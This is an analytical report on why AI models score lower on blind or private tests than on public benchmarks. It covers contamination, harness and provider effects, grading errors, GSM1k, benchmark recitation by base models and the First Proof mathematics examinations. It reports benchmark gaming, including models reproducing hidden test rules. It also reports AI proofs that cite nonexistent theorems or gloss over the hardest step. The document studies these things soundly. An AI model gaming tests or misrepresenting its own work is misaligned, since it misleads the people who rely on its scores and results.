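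A test can also be harder because its tasks are longer. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. With the same skill, a model could therefore score 95% on a published test of single steps and 36% on a blind test of whole tasks that gives no partial credit.

The result depends heavily on how reliable each step is. At 90% per step the model would finish about 12% of the tasks, and at 99% about 82%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. If it caught and fixed half of its errors, a 95% success rate per step would become 97.5%, and it would finish about 60% of the tasks. A modest improvement in the model's reliability, or in how well it checks its own work, can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

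### Weaker elicitation

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model on the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measures how much the harness, settings and provider affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The scores in this comparison ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

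Epoch AI found that harnesses matter most for weaker models, so the effect may be smaller for 2026 models. But GPT-6 Astra still solved two more First Proof problems with a harness than without one.

Prompts and settings mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, a simple test of 198 multiple-choice questions. Popular testing programs word the instructions differently and allow different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. Epoch AI tried several combinations with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got averages between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

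The largest differences came from the provider, the company whose computers run the model. Any company can host a model with public weights, but some do it badly. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond at some providers and below 40% at others, as The Decoder reports from Epoch AI's charts. Some providers refused requests at busy times, returned empty responses or cut answers short. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors persisted after three retries, so the lowest scores partly reflect bad service. It would not normally count such questions as wrong in its published results.

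These faults affected newer models more than established ones, so independent scores are least reliable just after a release, when people most want them. The interface used to reach a model can also change its score. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of AI agents, between its own interface and a standard one. On tests that run programs, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would have succeeded, so Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings.

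Secrecy can make these problems worse. A developer's own service is usually the best reference for how its model should perform, but Epoch AI notes that testers may avoid it for private benchmarks because outside providers often promise better data security. Those providers may run the model less well, and the resulting lower score would look like evidence of contamination.

Faults in the setup can also raise a score. The Decoder reports that a coding model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the test environment apparently contained later versions of the software, including the fixes, which the model read. This is contamination, since the answers were available during the test, but the tester's software caused it.

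### Stricter or faulty grading

A program that checks only the final answer gives full credit for a lucky guess or a flawed argument, whereas an expert who reads the whole solution may not. If a program grades the published test and an expert grades the blind one, the score will fall even when the questions are equally hard. The lower score is still informative, because a researcher needs the argument to be right.

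Faulty grading can also lower a blind score, but that drop doesn't reflect the model's ability. A grading program may reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format. Epoch AI warns that when a language model does the grading, the choice of grader can have a sizable effect. If the answer key is wrong, models lose points for correct answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 10 points.

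For tests with a known error rate, Epoch AI rescales scores in its combined index so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a score of 60% becomes 75%. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that models never match a wrong key, and it cannot show which models answered the faulty questions correctly.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer publishes a score of 80% for a model on a public test, and the model scores 30% on a blind test. An analyst with unlimited access changes one thing at a time.

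| Change | New score | Part of the gap | Study design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average of ten equally good variants instead of the best one | 77% | Selective reporting, 3 points | Obtain a full record of private scores |
| Replace the public questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty | 65% | Contamination, 12 points | Build a hidden counterpart |
| Use the blind test's own questions | 47% | Harder items, 18 points | Give both sets to the same experts, and to models that the authors did not select against |
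| Switch from the developer's harness to the tester's | 37% | Weaker elicitation, 10 points | Run both harnesses on the same questions |
| Switch from a corrected answer key to the tester's original key | 30% | Faulty grading, 7 points | Regrade the same responses |

The parts add up to 50 points, but a study with less access could easily assign them to the wrong causes. A hidden counterpart alone would show a fall from 80% to 65%, which combines the loss of memorized answers with the loss of the lucky gains that helped the winning variant get selected. Without the record of private scores, the analyst would attribute all 15 points to contamination. The 18 points for harder items could similarly include the lost benefit of tuning to the public test's style. If human experts did equally well on both sets of questions, the analyst should suspect lost tuning or the selection of questions that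 models fail, rather than greater difficulty in general.

The size of each change's effect also depends on the order in which the changes are made. The original key rejects about 19% of the model's correct answers, which removes 7 of the 37 points it had earned. Rejecting the same share at the beginning, when the score was 80%, would have removed about 15 points, and the other changes together would have accounted for less of the drop.

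Testing every combination of the five changes would take 32 scores. The analyst could then average each change's contribution to the gap over all 120 possible orders. This would divide the gap fairly for this model and these two tests, but would not predict the gap for other models or tests. Running two harnesses on two sets of questions takes only four scores and is enough to show whether a better harness helps more on the harder set. Regrading needs no new runs of the model, only saved responses and someone competent to read them.

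## Public tests compared with hidden counterparts

A hidden counterpart is a private test that matches a public one in content and difficulty. A tester gives a model both tests with the same harness, so that ideally they differ only in whether the questions were public. If the model does worse on the private test, the likely reason is that the public questions contaminated its training data or that its developer tuned it to the public test.

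The model's settings also have to be the same on the public and hidden tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on the same set of tests.

Difficulty is the hardest thing to hold fixed because nobody can measure it directly. One solution is to find a reference group that has seen neither set of questions, such as human volunteers or a model older than the public test. The tester then subtracts the reference group's gap from the model's:

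effect of exposure ≈ (model's public score − model's private score) − (reference group's public score − reference group's private score)

Suppose a model scores 85% on the public questions and 75% on the private ones, while human volunteers score 80% and 76%. The private questions seem to be about 4 points harder, so contamination or tuning would explain the other 6 points of the model's 10-point drop. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers human and model scores by the same amount, which is often only roughly true.

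### GSM1k and the models of 2024

OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 problems, in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a private counterpart written by people without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. The team requested short and long problems in roughly the same proportions as in GSM8k.

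A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This step and a general audit reduced 2,108 drafts to 1,375. The remaining problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8k, and earlier research had found that language models do worse with large numbers. The team therefore dropped another 170 problems to make the answers closer in size to GSM8k's, which left 1,205.

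The private GSM1k problems seem to match the public GSM8k problems well. Annotators asked to find the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15-minute sessions, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. The GSM1k problems may therefore be slightly easier, which would make the comparison understate contamination. But only 14 people took part in these sessions, solving about four problems each, so the test could easily miss a difference in difficulty of a few percentage points.

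Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text older than GSM8k, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. They are a suitable comparison group, but both models are so weak at arithmetic that their scores had little room to differ.

The largest drop from the public GSM8k to the private GSM1k was 8%. Cruz and Aji's figure of up to 13% comes from the first version of the GSM1k paper, which the team later revised. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the private problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models scored about the same on both tests, with several Claude models doing slightly better on GSM1k.

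GSM8k's test portion has 1,319 problems. For a model that scores around 80% on both the public and private tests, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points from chance alone. A drop of 8% is well outside that margin, but a drop of 2% for a single model could be due to chance. The comparison between model families is more convincing, because if the private problems had been harder, the GPT and Claude models should have fallen too.

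Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's problems tended to have larger gaps between their public and hidden test scores. This accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, so memorizing the exact wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training on near copies of the problems and tuning to the style of the test could account for some of the rest.

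The affected models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model over 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the scores of the frontier models of the time barely fell on the new problems. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The team leans toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap between its old and new scores, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

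If this is right, a gap of zero on an easy test is weak evidence of whether the model saw the questions. The best models of 2024 scored over 95% on GSM8k, so a memorized answer could rarely improve their scores. Memorized answers could raise scores much more on a test of research-level questions, most of which the same models might otherwise get wrong.

### Base models that write out the test

A more direct way to find contamination is to search a model's own output for test questions. The November 2026 paper *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes such a search of four base models for questions from 20 public benchmarks. A base model, which its developer has not yet trained to act as an assistant, simply continues the text it receives.

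Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a new question, and their software cuts the output off after the answer. Here the researchers let the models keep writing and looked in the output for other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer word for word. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing. Since none of the matching text was in the prompt, the model had almost certainly learned it in training.

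Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. After answering one problem, it wrote out the next four in order and copied the misspelling "examble" from the original. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8k. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while base models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%.

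These percentages are minimums. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, a stricter edition of HumanEval with the same problems, probably because HumanEval+ has rewritten reference solutions and reproducing the original solution does not count as a match. So a result of zero, which all four models had on MATH-500, does not show that a test stayed out of the training data.

To show how much the leaks matter, the researchers calculated an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. MiMo's average fell from 80.01 to 75.03, and the DeepSeek and Tencent models each lost less than 1.5 points.

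This recalculation assumes that ERNIE would have failed every question it had memorized. Alternatively, we can use the paper's figures to calculate scores on only the questions it did not recite.

| Test | ERNIE's original score | Share of questions leaked | Anti-Hack score | Score on the other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 96.3% | 3.66% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60% | 85.4% | 14.20% | about 97% |
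| GSM8k | 91.21% | 80.1% | 17.21% | about 86% |

On GSM8k, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others, a difference of 6 points. Its Anti-Hack score is 74 points below the original. Neither difference measures how much the leak raised ERNIE's score. ERNIE may also have trained on the questions it failed to recite, which would inflate the 86% too. Only new questions of the same difficulty, such as GSM1k's, could show how well it does without help from memory.

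The paper is therefore strong evidence that test questions entered the training data, but weak evidence of how far ERNIE's score overstates its ability. The fall from first to last place reflects the number of leaked questions and the severity of the penalty, so the resulting order is not a ranking of the models' real ability.

### Altered tasks and hidden rules

The same paper includes a comparison closer to a hidden counterpart. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and updates the solutions to match. With the same harness on both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

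The paper treats these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign that the models are overfitted to the original tasks. They may be, but an altered task can also be harder, for instance because a changed requirement conflicts with the rest of the code or with what any programmer would expect. If the changes had made the tasks harder for everyone, we would expect both models to fall by similar amounts, as they did. Skilled programmers could serve as the missing reference group by attempting both versions.

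Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an AI agent jobs to do through a computer's command line, then checks the results with tests the agent cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden tests check for all four voices. This evidence does not depend on matching the difficulty of public and unseen problems.

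While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced at least one such hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge identified the rules, so the counts may contain mistakes. A capable model could also guess some rules from general knowledge, such as the usual range of a soprano. But Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and K3.1 still followed the old rule, which is harder to explain by guessing.

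### Private tests in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into its Intelligence Index. In early September 2026, it raised the weight of private, held-out tests from 20% to 40% to make the index harder for AI companies to game. Version 5 followed on October 27 and raised the share to 60%, which includes tests with public questions and secret answers.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with a score of 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The largest change was in open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in the previous version to 12. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that were already downloadable scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's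 smaller models.

Kimi's widest reported gaps with Claude Opus 5.5 were on two datasets that Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* does not list as private. Kimi trailed by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new set of 70 research tasks. Artificial Analysis gives these tests weights of 10% and 15%, so they account for almost 7 of the 12 points between the two models. The overall gap is therefore weak evidence that private questions exposed inflated scores.

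The new version also dropped three tests and added or revised five, so the index changed in content and difficulty as well as secrecy. To isolate the effect of secrecy, the company would have to publish scores on matched public and private questions from the same test.

Even so, tuning may partly explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's results. It had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test whose hidden rules it had produced, but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A new public test can be nearly as unfamiliar to a model as a private one, because developers have had little time to train on it. But a weakness in science would produce the same pattern, and Kimi also trailed on the index's private physics test.

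That physics test shows how selection can lower a private score. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level problems, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the 30 easier problems every time, it would score 84% on the full set, and the 12-point difference would come entirely from which problems the company kept.

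AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, comes closest to a real comparison. In its latest revision, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had been public, along with those that nearly every model answered correctly, and added new ones. Scores fell by only 2 points on average, with a median drop of 0.6. Removing the easy questions would lower scores by itself, so making questions public had probably helped most models very little.

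The company also released a new public sample and adjusted it so that models score about the same on it as on the private questions. Similar scores at release therefore don't show whether the models are contaminated. But if later models do better on the public sample than on the private questions, their developers have probably trained on it, deliberately or not.

### Fresh software flaws

OpenAI compared its models' scores on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test, with their scores on an internal test it built from software flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on the internal test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 11.5%.

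If the two tests were equally hard, exposure would account for 61 of Astra's 100 points on the public test and for 67 of Sol's 78.5. Those effects are much larger than the 8% in GSM1k, and a difference in difficulty probably explains a good part of them. Flaws found in one summer are not a random sample of all flaws, and some may have survived years of earlier searches because they are hard to find or use. The two tests may also define success differently.

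The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing them with a reference group's scores on both tests could. The reference group could be security experts, for example, or a model whose training ended before the flaws in ExploitBench became public. A company that runs both tests can at least use the same harness and computing budget, which outsiders usually cannot do when they compare their own results with a published score.

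Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the public test, ExploitBench, and by 27.5 on the internal test of newer flaws, so better recall of ExploitBench does not explain its whole lead. The internal test can also measure improvement in later models, whereas Astra has already reached the maximum score on ExploitBench.

### The K Prize and SWE-rebench

The K Prize, a 2025 coding contest, produced one of the most widely quoted gaps between public and hidden test scores. Teams submitted their systems first, and the organizers then built the test from software problems reported on GitHub after the deadline. The winner solved 7.5% of them, while the best published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that also uses GitHub problems, were about 75% at the time.

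The problems were certainly unseen, but the two scores came from different systems. The contest ran entries on limited hardware without a network connection, which ruled out models available only through their developers' servers and favored small open ones. The systems near 75% used the best commercial models and far more computing power.

The problems were different too. SWE-bench Verified contains only problems that human reviewers judged clear and solvable, although OpenAI's later audits found faults in many of its tests. An unfiltered set of new reports probably includes more problems that are vague or practically impossible to solve.

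A fair comparison would run the winning entry on SWE-bench Verified under the contest's limits. If it scored 20% there, the gap would be 12.5 points rather than 67.5, and some of that would still be due to harder problems. Without such a run, nobody can confidently attribute more than a small part of the difference to contamination. The K Prize result is better evidence of what small open models could do on limited hardware in 2025.

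SWE-rebench removes some of these differences. It regularly collects new problems from GitHub and tests many models on them with the same standard harness, including the leading commercial models. It also flags results on problems older than the model.

Testing many models on the same fresh problems makes it easier to recognize a harder batch. If every model's score falls in one month, that month's problems were probably harder. If one model does well on problems from before its release and poorly on later ones, while other models' scores stay level, contamination is a better explanation. Weaker elicitation can still explain a score below the developer's own figure.

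### Public questions on which models do no better

Some comparisons find no advantage on public questions at all. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which vaccines the government funds for which patients. He published 30 questions and held back 112. The models answered 68.3% of the public questions correctly and 72.0% of the held-out ones. Only 7 of the 28 did better on the public questions. (Epstein calls all these scores "blind", by which he means that the model did not receive the text of the rule along with the question.)

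Models scored lower on the public questions, the opposite of what contamination would produce, most likely because those questions are harder. A larger share of them are about medical billing, where models did poorly, and a smaller share are about immunization and screening, where models did well. Based on the average score for each subject, this difference in mix predicts a gap of roughly 1 point. Chance could easily explain the rest, because there are only 30 public questions and each is worth more than 3 points.

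In a set this small, a single error in the answer key can noticeably shift the average score. The key for a public question about rheumatic fever followed a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Eight of the 28 models were right under the old key, compared with 18 under the corrected one. The correction raised the average on the public questions by about 1.2 points, a third of the remaining gap.

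Epstein rightly says that his comparison is not a test of contamination. A model could gain several points from having seen the public questions and still score lower on them than on the hidden ones if the public questions were hard enough. He also ran the tests from July to October 2026, so many of the 28 models had finished training before they could have learned much from the published sample.

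*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) matches its public and private questions more carefully. The benchmark has 1,670 items based on the decisions of three Thai courts. It keeps 500 of them private for its leaderboard, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. A second, published set has the same structure, so the mix of subjects cannot produce a gap in scores as it could in AusClinBench. Models reportedly score almost the same on the two sets.

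That is good evidence that the sets are equally hard, but weaker evidence about contamination. The answers in both sets come from published court decisions, so a model trained on those decisions would gain as much on the private questions as on the public ones. Such gains were probably small for most open-weight models, since only five could recall any Thai law without a search tool.

The public questions were also new when the team tested the models, so anyone wanting to train on them had had little time to do so. The same two sets will be a better test of contamination for models whose training began after the release. If those models score higher on the public questions than on the private ones, the gap will be hard to attribute to a difference in difficulty, because earlier models scored equally on both sets.

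## Examinations on unpublished mathematics

The research mathematicians who organize First Proof have tested AI systems three times in 2026, each time on ten new problems. The test has no public counterpart, so nobody can calculate a score gap from it. It is useful because it repeats roughly the same test on successive generations of models, although the organizers changed the rules considerably between rounds.

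| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit for the human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | anyone who wanted to | the organizers | the organizers |
| Attempts | unlimited, for about a week | one, within 24 hours | one, within 24 hours |
| Graders | open online discussion | 30 referees, 2 or 3 per proof | about 30 referees, 2 or 3 per proof |
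| Scoring | no formal scores | four grades, from "essentially flawless" to "reject" | −1 to 1 for correctness, with separate marks for exposition and attribution |

### February: an informal trial

The first ten questions came from the organizers' research, with at most one from each person. Most were lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues kept the proofs to about five pages because of the technical limits of AI systems at the time, and acknowledged that many of the questions were not important enough to publish on their own.

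They first tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, partly to check that the models could not find an existing answer. They turned off the setting that shares data for training, but Google kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. Both companies therefore had the questions, but not the human proofs, on their servers before the examination.

The organizers posted the questions on February 5 and released the answers on February 13. In their own tests, they gave each system one attempt and sent no follow-up messages. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs held up. Abouzaid and colleagues expected that they could have gotten better answers by talking with the models, so a mathematician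 using the same tools could probably have gotten more than two correct proofs.

OpenAI reported a much better result. *First Proof?* (2026) presents attempts by OpenAI's models at all ten problems. After consulting experts, the company named five attempts that it thought were probably correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, counted six, including the proof for problem 2, which was not among the five. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

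This result is not comparable with the organizers' two out of ten. OpenAI mostly used a model that it was still training and that nobody outside the company could test. Its staff worked on the problems for a week alongside mathematicians with relevant expertise, whereas the public models had one attempt and no help. OpenAI also based its count on its own reading of expert feedback, not on a verdict from independent referees. Pachocki said the method "leaves a lot to be desired."

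OpenAI's attempt was not strictly blind either. The human proofs were secret, so the model could not have memorized them, but the company's staff could read the questions before submitting any answers, which let them choose prompts to suit each problem and decide which attempts to pursue. The result is some evidence that OpenAI had a stronger model in February than the public did, but no one can say how many of the extra proofs came from the model rather than from the people helping it.

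Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* gives another figure for February, at least six problems solved out of ten. This figure counts a problem as solved if any of the participating AI systems solved it. The organizers also found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check, and often could not tell how much of the work a human had done. They decided to run the next examination themselves.

### June: a formal examination

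For the second batch, the organizers asked mathematicians in many fields for problems whose solution needed a nonstandard insight. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under a zero-data-retention arrangement, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. Each also wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it worked, and how long it took to find. An outside expert checked every human solution.

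The contributors then tried the candidate problems on several commercial models, for up to 30 minutes per attempt. They discarded two problems because a model had found a paper from which the answer followed easily. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organizers eventually selected. The contributors did not use ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest model in the later examination, for this screening because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention.

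Only public models and harnesses built on them could enter. Abouzaid and colleagues ran each entry on a fresh cloud computer, gave it the ten problems in a single file, and required ten finished proofs within 24 hours. OpenAI entered ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with a short prompt that asked for a complete and rigorous proof. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University entered ProofCouncil, and a UCLA team entered the Moonshot Harness, both harnesses based mainly on the same model. A Princeton team entered Momus, a harness built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

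Referees graded each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. The organizers told referees that a proof with a mathematical gap needed only minor revisions if they would trust an expert to repair the gap without anyone checking the repair. A correct proof had to receive at least that grade, however poor its writing and citations were.

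Nature described the examination as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The examination could not establish Nature's further claim that the AI systems had not matched the skills of top mathematicians. The human score is ten out of ten only because the organizers restricted the examination to problems that somebody had already solved. Nobody gave a group of mathematicians the same ten problems and 24 hours, and a specialist in computability theory would presumably have struggled with the one on von Neumann algebras.

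### Why the June scores differ between sources

Under the editors' final decisions, ProofCouncil passed six problems, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* instead gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro "four to five," and explains that some proofs were borderline.

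ProofCouncil's possible seventh pass probably comes from Problem 6. It submitted nothing for that problem because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it, since ChatGPT-5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT-5.5 Pro on the other nine problems. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to nine and OpenAI's model by two to seven, which implies June scores of seven and five.

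Problem 3 could move ProofCouncil's score in the other direction. It concerns a set of coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The question is for which values of p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, for every choice of weights. ProofCouncil proved this for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The contributors' own proof covers every p up to 10<sup>−46</sup> and leaves most of the range below 1/3 open.

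Neither proof answers the whole question. The referees judged ProofCouncil's work correct and partly new, and recommended minor revisions, so it passed. If only complete answers earned credit, ProofCouncil would score five.

Momus's single pass is a poor guide to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its team reported technical faults that corrupted the run.

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's attempts cost $117 in total, or about $23 per pass. ProofCouncil cost $3,186, or $531 per pass. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 and passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, at 41 times the price. ProofCouncil's result suggests that a good harness can solve problems its base model cannot, but the UCLA result shows that a larger computing budget does not guarantee this. The distinction between a model and a harness is also not entirely clear, because ChatGPT-5.5 Pro is itself several models in one framework, according to Scientific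 American.

### A problem that one system solved

Problem 5 concerns a randomly moving string. The string is fixed at height zero at both ends, random noise jostles every point on it, and tension smooths it out. It is also pushed sharply upward wherever its height is zero. An equilibrium is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that does not change with time. Earlier work had shown that an equilibrium exists, and the problem was to determine whether there could be more than one.

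Ruling out a second equilibrium is hard here because the push is infinitely concentrated at a single height, and the usual methods need a smoother force. The three contributors took four to five weeks to prove that there is only one equilibrium, and the proof required people with different expertise.

ProofCouncil first bounded the effect of the push by dividing time into short intervals, estimating the effect in each one, and combining the estimates with a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma. The resulting bound means that the push is only a small disturbance to a simpler equation without it, whose equilibrium mathematicians understand well. If the simpler equilibrium gives a set of shapes probability zero, the pushed string also has probability zero of being in that set at a later time. A classical argument then rules out a second equilibrium.

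All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. It used the sewing lemma differently from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. Their complaints were about the writing. For example, it left some notation undefined and did not tell the reader how important the first lemma would be.

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro failed at one step of the same problem. It correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, then cited a published theorem to prove that there is only one. The proof needed a property to hold for every starting shape, but the theorem guarantees it only for almost every starting shape. Any exceptions have probability zero under the known equilibrium, but a second equilibrium could consist entirely of them, so the theorem does not settle whether there is only one.

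The submission is wrong about this property, even though it identifies the property as the key point. The referees noted that a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. Anyone who relied on a quick reading, or on a grader that checks only whether the final answer is "at most one," would have marked the proof correct.

ProofCouncil spent $313 on this problem, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro spent $11, and the UCLA harness spent $642. The UCLA harness listed several conditions that would imply a unique equilibrium but proved none of them. Each system ran only once, so some of the difference between them may be luck.

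### A problem that no system solved

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, is about two four-dimensional boxes, R and S, with side lengths R₁ to R₄ and S₁ to S₄, each ordered from shortest to longest. It considers a map that takes R onto S, covers it once overall, sends the boundary of R to the boundary of S, and never increases the area of a two-dimensional surface. Such a map cannot increase four-dimensional volume either, so R must have at least as much volume as S.

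Guth's proposition says that R needs something more if its shortest side is much shorter than that of S. For some fixed positive constant k, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these must hold:

R₃R₄ > k S₃S₄, or volume of R > k × (volume of S) × √(S₃/S₂)

So either the largest face of R has an area at least comparable to that of S, or R's volume exceeds a bound that grows as the middle two sides of S become more unequal.

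Guth's new idea was to take a flat rectangle inside S and the surface in R that the map sends to it, remove each from its box, and study what is left. The leftover spaces have a more complicated topology than the boxes, which gives a way to prove that the surface in R must have a large area. He estimated that the proposition took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time.

ProofCouncil made real progress at a cost of $951. It found some of the ideas in Guth's solution but not the most novel one. It reduced the proposition to a complicated inequality but gave no reason to believe the inequality, and it stated clearly that it had not proved the result. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.

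ChatGPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the proposition itself, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. That paper contains no such theorem. Momus relied on two inequalities that a simple check would have ruled out. Scaling every side of both boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so each inequality fails for some value of c.

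A system could solve Problem 5 by adapting a known tool to a new setting, whereas Problem 4 seems to have needed an idea that was not in the literature. This fits the broader pattern in the referees' reports, where the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. The systems tended to write out the routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, often with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim.

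However, the systems found arguments different from the human ones on three problems, so their successes were not mere retrieval. Persistence also helped. Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that in one case an AI system had completed a proof by a route that the problem's authors had noticed but found too tedious to follow.

### Human effort was a poor guide to difficulty

The contributors' advance statements make it possible to compare how hard the problems were for people and for AI systems.

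| June problem | Time or difficulty for humans, as the contributors described it | Passing proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random string | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
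| 6, lattice theory | four to five months | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof of the lattice problem (Problem 6) for $11, although two mathematicians had solved it only after several months of serious effort. It failed on the problem that Guth had solved in a fraction of two weeks. The human times are rough, and the months spent on Problem 6 include work on the larger conjecture it came from. But a forecaster who expected AI systems to solve first the problems that took humans the least time would have predicted these results badly.

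### October: better scores and a penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees now marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with terrible citations no longer had to receive the same grade as one with a small mathematical gap. The organizers also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

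Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. A proof counted as correct if its correctness score was at least 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1.

| System | Base model | Web search | Proofs submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | mainly GPT-6 Astra, with models from three companies | yes | 10 | 9 |
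| GPT-6 Astra | entered directly, at maximum effort | yes | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort | no | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | no | 10 | 0 |

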